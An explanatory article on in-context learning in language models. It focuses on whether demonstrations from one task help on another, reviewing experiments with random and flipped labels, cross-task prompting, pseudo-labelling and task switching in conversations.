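# In-context learning across tasks: why demonstrations often fail to carry over

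## What is in-context learning, and what would it mean for it to carry over to another task?

In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to the model. For example, if a user writes out a few customer reviews labeled good or bad and adds an unlabeled one, the model will usually label it in the same way. Researchers who study in-context learning across tasks look at what happens when the examples come from one task and the question from another, such as labeled reviews followed by a chemistry question. Such examples sometimes make the answers more accurate and sometimes less.

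A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers can later adjust the weights again to suit a particular task, a process called fine-tuning that typically takes thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. Anything the model learns this way comes from the prompt, the text it receives as input, and deleting the examples from the prompt removes their effect.

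### The parts of a prompt

Here is a complete prompt for sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a text expresses approval or disapproval:

```
Decide whether each sentence is Positive or Negative.

Sentence: The waiter was quick and friendly. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: My soup arrived cold. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: I would gladly eat here again. Sentiment:
```

The format follows a template in *Structured Prompting* (2022), a paper on fitting up to a thousand examples into a prompt. The first line is an instruction. The next part contains two demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an input with its output. The last line contains the query, which is the new input, and ends where the answer should go. The label space is the set of answers the task allows, in this case "Positive" and "Negative".

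In symbols, a prompt contains M demonstrations, D = (x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M), and a query x. The model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y | D, x), and its prediction is the most probable answer in the label space Y:

ŷ = argmax p(y | D, x), with y ranging over Y.

M is 2 in the restaurant prompt. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the ability almost this way and counts the instruction as an optional part of D.

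Experimenters determine a model's prediction in different ways, and the choice affects the scores. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, therefore compared the likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tests. On three datasets they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, to correct for phrases that are common regardless of the question. Other researchers let the model write freely and check the text against the right answer. A model that writes freely can give an answer outside the label space, such as "Delicious", and be marked wrong even if it judged the sentence correctly.

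Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations (M = 0), one-shot prompting uses one, and few-shot prompting uses a handful, although Brown and colleagues used "few" to mean as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. By their definition, a zero-shot prompt still contains an instruction in plain language, so comparing zero-shot with few-shot prompting measures what the demonstrations add to the instruction.

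A demonstration can also include the steps that lead to its answer, called a chain of thought. After the question "A box holds 12 eggs and 3 are broken; how many are whole?", a plain demonstration would give only "9", while one with a chain of thought might give "12 − 3 = 9, so the answer is 9". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a few-shot version, in which each demonstration has a question, reasoning and an answer, and a zero-shot version, in which the prompt just adds "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, even without such prompting, because their developers have trained them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). A demonstration that contains reasoning gives a model a method to carry over, as well as a link between inputs and labels.

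### GPT-3 and after

The term "in-context learning" dates from 2020, when Brown and colleagues at OpenAI used it in their paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They credited the approach to 2019 work on GPT-2, which had weak results and answered only 4% of the questions in a dataset called Natural Questions. GPT-3 made the ability widely known because its scores came close to those of fine-tuned systems and sometimes passed them. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, it was right 64.3% of the time with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with many. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, and the gap between accuracy with many demonstrations and with none often widened as the models grew.

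Demonstrations did not always help, even though they came from the same task as the query. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format, which the zero-shot prompts did not use. The few-shot format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%. Brown and colleagues also deliberately left open whether a model that succeeds with demonstrations has learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from pretraining.

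In-context learning has also been reported in models that generate video. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Video models are in-context learners*, which tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5. With no change to their weights, both did better with examples in the prompt than without, and across many visual and reasoning tasks their error rates fell as the number of examples rose. Models that interpret video have benefited less. In *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of specialised actions, vision-language models made small and uneven gains from example clips. People who saw three clips and a written definition improved by 13.6 percentage points, to 82.7%.

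### Three meanings of "generalise"

In all these results, the examples in the prompt illustrate the task that the model must then perform. Whether in-context learning "generalises" beyond this case can mean several different questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

The weakest sense of carrying over is generalisation to new inputs. The demonstrations and the query share a task, but the query contains a new input, for example a restaurant review that is not among the demonstrations. Ordinary few-shot scores, such as GPT-3's on TriviaQA, measure this.

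Generalisation to a new task means that the model can do a task absent from its training when the prompt contains demonstrations of that same task. Brown and colleagues tried to test this by asking GPT-3 to unscramble words and to use an invented word in a sentence after one definition. But it is hard to be sure that a task never appeared in 300 billion tokens of training text. OpenAI tried to remove overlaps between its test questions and the training text, but a bug in the filter let some through, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

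In cross-task transfer the demonstrations come from a source task and the query from a different target task, so that the model predicts from p(y | D_S, x_T), where S stands for source and T for target. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, tested exactly this arrangement, known as cross-task prompting. Their prompt consists of a definition of the source task, d_S, one solved example of it, a definition of the target task, d_T, and the query:

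ŷ_T = argmax p(y | d_S, x_S, y_S, d_T, x_T).

The definitions mark where one task ends and the other begins, which matters because the two may have different label spaces. In the restaurant prompt, this would mean keeping both reviews and replacing the last line with a new instruction and a chemistry question.

Cross-task transfer is the central question for anyone who has examples of old tasks and none of the new one. It is also the vaguest of the three, because there is no set standard for how much two tasks must differ to count as different. Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, tested transfer between the easy and hard sections of the same collection of science exam questions, and from part-of-speech labelling to medical questions. Both count as cross-task, but success on the first pair would be poor evidence about the second.

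Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) draw different distinctions in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They ask how novel the thing learned is, how many forms of presentation the model can learn it from, and how flexibly the model can apply it afterwards. The first question matches generalisation to a new task. The third is close to cross-task transfer, but not the same. For example, a model shown a function on whole numbers might have to apply it to fractions, or by analogy to letters or subway stops, and in simple cases it can. The rule stays the same in these examples while the kind of input changes, whereas a review classifier and a chemistry quiz may have no rule in common.

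Success in one sense does not establish success in another. A model may classify new reviews correctly because it recognizes a familiar task from the demonstrations, which doesn't help if the query belongs to a different task. Source-task examples can also raise a score just by showing a format, such as a short answer after a colon, without any rule carrying over. Brown and colleagues found that more demonstrations of the target task usually helped, but when Chatterjee and colleagues added more source-task examples, accuracy on most target tasks did not change, and on some it fell.

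### Positive and negative transfer

Transfer is positive when source-task material in the prompt raises accuracy on the target task, and negative when it lowers it. Both terms are incomplete without a baseline. Write A(D_S) for the accuracy on the target task with source demonstrations, A(∅) for the zero-shot accuracy and A(D_T) for the accuracy with demonstrations of the target task itself. Two different quantities then have a claim to the name:

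- transfer against zero-shot: A(D_S) − A(∅)
- transfer against in-task demonstrations: A(D_S) − A(D_T)

The zero-shot comparison shows whether borrowed examples are better than none, which matters to a user with no labelled examples of the target task. The in-task comparison shows whether borrowed examples can replace examples from the target task. Most studies that report positive or negative transfer mean the comparison with zero-shot. Each accuracy should be an average over many queries and many choices of demonstration, because a single prompt may contain an unusually helpful example. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines performance as an average of this kind.

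The two quantities can have opposite signs. The figures below are percentages of correct answers from Chatterjee and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights.

| Target task | Source task | Zero-shot | Source demonstration | Target demonstration | Against zero-shot | Against in-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 8.0 | 49.0 | 67.4 | +41.0 | −18.4 |
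| Financial-Phrasebank (sentiment of financial news) | SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 34.1 | 65.0 | 33.3 | +30.9 | +31.7 |
| Social-i-QA (everyday social situations) | BoolQ | 41.1 | 40.3 | 43.3 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

On SciQ, the yes-or-no example improves accuracy a lot over zero-shot, but a science question with its answer works much better. On Financial-Phrasebank, a film review used as the example beats both baselines, but the in-task baseline is only 33.3%, which a model would get by guessing among the three labels. On Social-i-QA, accuracy falls less than one percentage point below zero-shot, a difference too small to mean much on a test of about 500 queries.

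The model's zero-shot score of 8.0% on SciQ is far below the roughly 25% that blind guessing would yield on its four-option questions. Chatterjee and colleagues let the model write its answers freely, and without an example it probably often wrote something that was not one of the options. If so, much of the 41-point gain came from better-formed answers, and little of it had to do with science or yes-or-no questions. Results for the same pair of tasks in GPT-3.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, fit this explanation. Its zero-shot accuracy on SciQ was already 91.2%, and with the BoolQ example it was 90.6%.

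## What does a model take from its demonstrations?

If a yes-or-no question improves a model's answers to science questions, it must convey something besides science. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four things that demonstrations can convey. The restaurant prompt shows all four: a format (an input, then a label), a label space ("Positive" and "Negative"), a kind of input (short remarks about restaurants) and a rule linking inputs to labels (praise goes with "Positive" and complaint with "Negative").

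To find out whether a model uses the rule, researchers change the labels and leave the rest of the prompt alone. They have done this in three main ways:

| Labels | "The waiter was quick and friendly." | "My soup arrived cold." | Rule in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Negative | The usual one |
| Random | Negative | Negative | None |
| Flipped | Negative | Positive | The usual one, reversed |
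| Arbitrary | 1 | 0 | The usual one, under new names |

A model that relies on the rule in its demonstrations should do badly when the labels are random, give reversed answers when they are flipped, and still manage the task when they are arbitrary.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues compared demonstrations with correct labels to demonstrations with random labels in six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Most prompts held 16 demonstrations. They used each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even with every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights,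 kept 97% of its gain over zero-shot on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. With these inputs, GPT-J using the direct method did worse on multiple choice than it did with no demonstrations. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but barely changed them with the channel method, where the model does not have to produce a label. Showing only the inputs, or only the labels, was about as bad as showing no demonstrations. The models could choose only among the allowed labels, so the demonstrations were doing more than getting them to answer in a valid form.

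### Locating a task the model already knows

Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the rule. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already argued that demonstrations mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it learned in pretraining. Some theorists treat locating the task as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt belongs to. Translation is a persuasive example of a task learned in pretraining, because ten sentence pairs contain far too little French to teach anyone to translate it.

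Reynolds and McDonell tested the idea on French-to-English translation, which they scored by overlap with human translations (BLEU). Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, scored 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's format and 33.3 with no examples and a simple prompt that put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" before the space for the translation. The smaller Babbage scored slightly higher with the ten examples (25.1) than with the simple prompt (23.5), so the result depends on the model as well as the prompt.

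Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered Curie's score to 27.6, but with ten examples it was back at 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell judged from the outputs that the model had treated the single example as an earlier part of a continuing story. A demonstration's content can therefore mislead a model even when the demonstration shows the right task and a correct answer.

### When correct labels matter

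Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that Min and colleagues' averages hid large differences between tasks. They fitted a straight line to accuracy y as the percentage s of correct labels changed:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong (slope β₁ = 0.309). Random labels on a two-way task are wrong about half the time, so at this slope they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Low slopes were mostly from tasks on which the model barely beat guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

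Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with the open Llama and Falcon models. They added demonstrations until the prompt was full, and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. When correct demonstrations did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered that probability. They suggested several reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little effect. Min and colleagues used only sixteen demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as more are added. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly. Accuracy can also stay the same while the model becomes much less confident. The small effect that Min and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to how random labels affect large models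 with long prompts.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Both results make sense if models have two separate abilities, as Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the demonstrations and then applying what pretraining taught. Task learning means acquiring a new input-output rule from the pairs. If a model only recognises the task, it does not matter which label stands beside which input:

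p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Demonstrations with random labels contain the same kinds of inputs and labels as correct ones, but the labels no longer match the inputs, so they test only whether a model recognizes the task. To test whether a model can learn the task from the demonstrations, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned them for each prompt, and removed any wording that revealed the task.

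These tests covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models. Accuracy with random labels changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models hardly benefited from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion weights, did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

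The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both through pretraining and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

Arbitrary labels are an imperfect test of learning, as Pan and colleagues acknowledged. A model that learns to use 1 for "Positive" may still be classifying sentiment as it did before and have learned only a new label.

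If a public dataset was in the pretraining text, demonstrations from it might also improve accuracy by helping the model recall answers. Kossen and colleagues ruled this out for one task by using private messages between two of the paper's authors. The models had to identify who wrote each message, and they could not have learned the two writing styles from pretraining. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Some in-context learning is therefore more than recall, though the experiment does not measure how much memorisation adds to scores on public benchmarks.

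### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels in demonstrations tests whether a model follows the rule in the prompt or the one it learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class and scored their answers against the true labels. On a task with two classes, accuracy below 50% would mean that the model had adopted the reversed rule. When the researchers flipped all the labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model later than GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, and that of smaller models hardly changed.

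Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM better at learning new labels but worse at giving familiar ones a new meaning. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. When familiar labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, a sign that it was following the flipped labels, while Flan-PaLM's did not fall below chance.

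Contrary to Wei and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues found that small models also changed their predictions when the labels were flipped, and that large models did not fully override their training. Accuracy with flipped labels rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. When the researchers switched from one labelling rule to the other halfway through the prompt, the models favoured the rule closer to the query, even after seeing equal numbers of examples of each.

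More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using at most eight demonstrations. It reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and concluded that such models cannot adopt inverted label meanings. But the rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

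Agreement with the flipped labels is more informative. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 52.6% and 51.6% on two sets of film reviews, about chance. The model had stopped following its usual rule without adopting the reversed one, much like GPT-3 in Wei and colleagues' tests. The design made a full reversal harder because the instruction still asked for the review's sentiment, which contradicted the demonstrations. The prompt may also have been too short, since accuracy on the reviews had fallen by only 5 to 10 points after one demonstration but by more than 40 after eight.

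On one dataset, even demonstrations with wrong labels improved accuracy. The same model classified pairs of questions as duplicates or not, and its accuracy was 40.6% with no demonstrations, 71.6% with eight whose labels were flipped and 78.4% with eight labeled correctly. These figures exclude unreadable answers, so better formatting cannot explain the gain. The demonstrations may have corrected a bias toward one of the two labels.

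### Formats, templates and topics

How much of the benefit comes from the form of the answer? Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, let four instruction-tuned models answer freely, with and without five random demonstrations, and sorted the changes into three groups. Label-space gains came from answers that had been outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" on a two-way sentiment task. Format gains came from answers that had been in the set but in wording the scoring program did not recognise. The remainder, which they called discrimination, was the net number of acceptable answers that changed from wrong to right, divided by the number of queries:

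(wrong to right − right to wrong) / N.

Most of the improvement came from label space and format. Demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but introduced about as many new errors. On hate speech and on tasks with many classes, the net effect on discrimination between labels was negative for every model tested. Incorrect labels barely weakened the gains in label space and format, which helps explain why random labels had done so little harm. A detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as the demonstrations.

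Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested which words in the prompt most affect accuracy. A language model computes a representation (a list of numbers) for each token and uses attention to draw on these representations when it processes later tokens. The researchers ran the whole prompt through the model, then blocked the query's access to one type of token at a time, always leaving the labels visible. In five models from the Llama and Mistral families, blocking the template, meaning repeated markers such as "Article:" and "Answer:", lowered average accuracy by 23 to 34 points, while blocking the content words of the examples lowered it by less than 4 points. The gap was much smaller in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, which averaged 81.4% accuracy without the template and 85.6% without the content words.

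The content words still had an indirect effect. A Llama model with 33 billion weights scored 80.1% when Bai and colleagues only hid these words from the query, and 70.4% when they deleted them from the prompt. The template tokens evidently carried information from the text around them. Accuracy also fell when random strings replaced the template, and in most models it fell further if the strings changed from one demonstration to the next, so repetition helped as well.

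The content of the demonstrations can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-J to sort news articles into world, sports, business and technology. One article, about video games, should have been labelled technology. The model answered "business" after four correctly labelled examples that mostly had something to do with business, and "sports" after four that leaned towards sport. Both sets contained one example of each label, in the same order. Jang and colleagues call this the demonstration shortcut, in which the model relies on what it already associates with the examples' words instead of learning how inputs relate to labels.

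Their method estimates the pull and corrects for it. The model labels each demonstration's input using the other demonstrations, once as written and once with its words shuffled. The method then divides each label's probability for the query by the average probability that label received across these predictions. Across 27 datasets, GPT-J's macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, rose from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with arbitrary ones.

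### When demonstrations overcome training

Demonstrations with flipped labels require a model to give words the wrong meaning. Large models more readily follow demonstrations that require them to rely on evidence over expectation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models that take both images and text. Such models often answer "2" when shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible. The researchers added solved examples of the same task, such as a dog with five legs, and balanced the labels so that the model could not gain by favouring a common answer.

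With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on images that contradicted expectations but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the model had learned only the answer format from the demonstrations, its accuracy should have risen about equally on both. The smaller 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual images.

The demonstrations seem to have brought out an ability the models already had. Hiding the parts of the image associated with the expected answer, without any demonstrations, also raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs, from 40.9% to 58.8%. Demonstrations did not reliably improve a weak ability. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no expectation about animals could interfere, demonstrations raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it below zero-shot for others.

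### What can carry over to another task

The format is the easiest to reuse of the four things a demonstration conveys. An example that puts a short answer after a question can help with almost any other short-answer question. A label space carries over only if both tasks allow the same answers; otherwise the model may give answers that the target task does not accept. The kind of input usually changes with the task, and Min and colleagues' experiment suggests that this hurts performance, since unrelated sentences did so there. A rule specific to one task, such as which restaurant reviews count as positive, cannot help with another.

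Examples from another task should therefore help most when a model understands the target task but answers in the wrong form, as LLaMA-2 7B probably did on the science questions. They should also help when the two tasks share a rule, as in classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news.

Cross-task prompts have their own disadvantages. The template often changes between the source example and the query, which breaks the repetition that helped in Bai and colleagues' tests, and the source example's topic may bias the answer towards that topic. A general approach, such as counting what is in the picture instead of recalling what is typical, might still carry over between tasks. Wang and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because their demonstrations came from the same task as the query.

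## What happens when the demonstrations come from a different task?

In an early systematic test of cross-task prompting, Chatterjee and colleagues tried all 50 pairings of ten source tasks with five target tasks. Three of the sources were multiple-choice tests on easy school science, everyday knowledge and reading comprehension. The other seven covered yes-or-no questions, news topics, film-review sentiment, comparing two texts (two tasks) and tagging every word in a sentence (two tasks). Four of the targets were also multiple-choice tests: hard school science (ARC-Challenge), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), SciQ and Social-i-QA. The fifth was Financial-Phrasebank. Each prompt contained one solved source example, chosen because it was the closest in meaning to the query.

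LLaMA-2 7B benefited most. Its average accuracy rose from 18.4% in the zero-shot setting to 38.1%, a relative gain of 107%. The relative gain was 18.6% for the 13B version and only 3.2% for GPT-3.5. The 7B model's zero-shot accuracy was well below the 28% or so that guessing would score on this mix of tasks.

### Knowledge or format

The 7B model's zero-shot accuracy on the medical questions was 4.2%, even further below the 25% expected from guessing than its SciQ score. Here too, it probably wrote many answers that the scoring did not accept. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a case in which the 13B model wrote out the correct option instead of its letter and got no credit. With a source example, the 7B model scored between 23% and 33% on the medical questions, still close to guessing.

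An appendix to the paper contains a cleaner test. The researchers reran the prompts and took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, which ruled out invalid answers. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy under both methods, in per cent, with the source columns averaged over all ten sources.

| Target task | Guessing | Free answer, zero-shot | Free answer, source example | Valid labels only, zero-shot | Valid labels only, source example |
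|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
| MedMCQA | 25 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 28.2 |
| SciQ | 25 | 8.0 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| Social-i-QA | 33 | 41.1 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
| Financial-Phrasebank | 33 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| Average | 28 | 18.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 41.3 |

The 107% gain disappears when only valid labels are allowed. On SciQ, the source examples now reduce accuracy. The yes-or-no example that had seemed to add 41 points lowers it by 9.8 points, from 59.6% to 49.8%. The 13B model keeps a small average gain, from 58.2% to 60.6%.

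Some sources still helped, and they shared a format with the target. On ARC-Challenge, SciQ and Social-i-QA, the three multiple-choice sources raised the 7B model's accuracy in eight of nine pairs. The seven other sources did not raise it in any of their 21 pairs. The multiple-choice sources can't have helped by making valid answers more common, since the model could only give valid answers. A worked multiple-choice question may show the model how to weigh options, or the other formats may distract it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

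Financial-Phrasebank is the exception, because every source helped there. The 7B model's zero-shot score was close to guessing even with valid labels, so the model may have heavily favoured one label, and an example of any kind may have reduced that bias. The same target also accounts for GPT-3.5's whole gain. With free answers, its score on this financial sentiment task rose from 57.5% to an average of 73.4%, while its average on the four multiple-choice targets fell from 72.9% to 71.7%.

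Instruction tuning removes much of the need to take a format from another task's example. LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the version tuned for conversation, averaged 54.0% with no examples and 49.5% with an example from another task. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this as a smaller gain than the base model's, but it is an average loss of 4.5 percentage points. Only the three multiple-choice source tasks raised the chat model's average.

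### When the model copies the wrong labels

The worst results came from the two source tasks that tag words. One labels each word with its part of speech, and the other marks names of people, places and organisations. After a single example from one of these tasks, the 7B model's accuracy on Financial-Phrasebank fell from 34.1% to 1.4% and 0.4% respectively, and the 13B model's fell from 65.4% to 2.2% and 13.2%. When asked whether a sentence about company sales was positive, negative or neutral, the 13B model answered with a string of part-of-speech tags, even though the prompt had just defined the new task and listed its three labels.

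The model could still classify sentiment. When the researchers allowed only the three valid labels, the same word-tagging examples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 36.3% to 50.5% in one case and 53.5% in the other. Its free answers would still be unusable, but the remedy is to constrain the output. GPT-3.5 was less prone to copying. It scored 57.5% with neither example, 50.3% after the part-of-speech example and 64.3% after the names example.

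Copying also happens when the source and target tasks use the same labels. When a source question closely resembled the query and the source answer was D, the 13B model sometimes answered D too, regardless of the correct option. Constraining the output doesn't prevent this error, because D is a valid answer.

The task definitions helped somewhat. Removing the source task's definition lowered average accuracy from 38.1% to 33.8% for the 7B model and from 56.4% to 51.6% for the 13B model.

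### Choosing, adding and mixing source examples

These results depend on choosing the examples carefully. When Chatterjee and colleagues drew source examples at random, the 7B model's accuracy often fell sharply. With random everyday-knowledge questions as the source, it scored 0% on all four multiple-choice targets, although well-matched questions from that source had given it some of its best results. A score of zero again suggests that the model gave invalid answers. Accuracy on other source-target pairs hardly changed. With news-topic examples, the model scored 26.1% on the medical questions when the examples were random and 26.8% when they were similar.

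Adding more source examples does not reliably help. On hard science questions, LLaMA-2 13B scored 59.2% with one easy science question as a demonstration and 66.4% with four. These two tasks were the closest pair in the study. On Social-i-QA, going from one reading-comprehension example to four lowered the model's score from 63.7% to 49.3%.

Mixing examples from several source tasks did not remove the need to choose a good source. The 7B model averaged 47.8% with four examples from the best single source, the same with one example from each of the four best sources, and 44.6% with examples from four random sources. The 13B model did slightly worse with either mixture than with its best source. These prompts put examples of different tasks side by side, but no query required the model to combine the tasks.

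Adding a source example to a correct example of the target task does not reliably help either. The 7B model averaged 45.2% with one target example alone. Putting a source example before the target example lowered that model's average for six of the ten sources, and lowered the 13B model's average for seven. The three multiple-choice sources raised the average for both models.

A user would need to know in advance which source task to take demonstrations from. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of the task definitions can partly guide this choice. In 80% of cases, the source task whose definition was represented most like the target's also helped most. This result is for free answers, so it may partly reflect which source best conveys the answer format.

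### Turning borrowed examples into examples of the target task

Examples from another task can also be used to label target questions. A user who has target questions without answers can have the model answer a few of them by cross-task prompting, then use those questions and the model's answers, called pseudo-labels, as ordinary demonstrations. Chatterjee and colleagues tried this with eight target questions, choosing each answer by a vote over the outputs from all the source tasks' prompts.

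| Model | Human labels | Pseudo-labels from zero-shot prompts | Pseudo-labels from cross-task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 47.6 | 26.9 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 62.1 | 40.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.3 |

The figures are average accuracies on the five targets, in per cent. For the LLaMA models, cross-task pseudo-labels worked as well as human labels and far better than pseudo-labels made without examples. However, the format problem also affects this comparison. The 7B model scored 3.3% on SciQ when given demonstrations it had labelled zero-shot, presumably because it repeated its own malformed answers. Restricting the zero-shot labels to valid options might have closed much of the gap.

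In *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a pool of 500 target questions but had the language model label only 100 of them. A small neural network then spread those labels to the other 400, using a graph that links similar question-answer pairs. The network was trained to avoid treating two options of the same question alike. The researchers also used graphs to choose the source examples, comparing each example's neighbours as well as its text.

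With four demonstrations per prompt, LLaMA-2 13B averaged 68.9% using the pseudo-labelled pool, 69.7% using a pool with correct labels, and 62.7% using source examples placed directly in the prompt. Pseudo-labelling did not help GPT-3.5, which averaged 78.1% with pseudo-labelled examples and 78.8% with source examples. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations for the 7B model on two of the targets. Accuracy fell with more source examples but kept rising with more pseudo-labelled target examples, which is a good reason to convert source examples into pseudo-labelled target examples when the prompt has room for many.

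The method still depends indirectly on labelled data from the target task. Chen and colleagues selected the source for each target using scores that Chatterjee and colleagues had published, and computing those scores required correct answers to target questions. Chen and colleagues name the choice of source as an open problem.

### Changing the subject in a conversation

Examples from another task often reach a prompt by accident. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation as part of its input, so a user who asks for several summaries and then poses an algebra problem has written a cross-task prompt. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of 15 such switches using five datasets. They filled the history with up to six requests from one task, each with a correct answer, and compared accuracy on the next request, from a different task, with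 zero-shot accuracy.

Accuracy fell most on abstract algebra. The table shows how much accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions changed after six earlier turns, as a percentage of the zero-shot score.

| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |
| Film-review sentiment | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |
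| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |

The drops look larger than they are. The algebra test has only 99 questions, and Mistral answered 21.2% of them correctly with no history, which is below chance. Its 22.6% drop is relative to that score and amounts to about five questions. GPT-4 was the only model clearly above chance, at 58.6%, and its worst drop was also about five questions. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. GPT-3.5's loss when switching from tweets to algebra has a spread of 11.9 points either way, and the paper elsewhere reports a 6.5% gain for the same switch.

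Switching tasks barely affected scores on film-review sentiment, where the test has over a thousand items and all four models start near 90%. The largest loss was 5.3%, for Llama after algebra, and most changes were under 2%. Some switches helped. GPT-4's score on questions about tweets rose by 25.6% after a run of film reviews.

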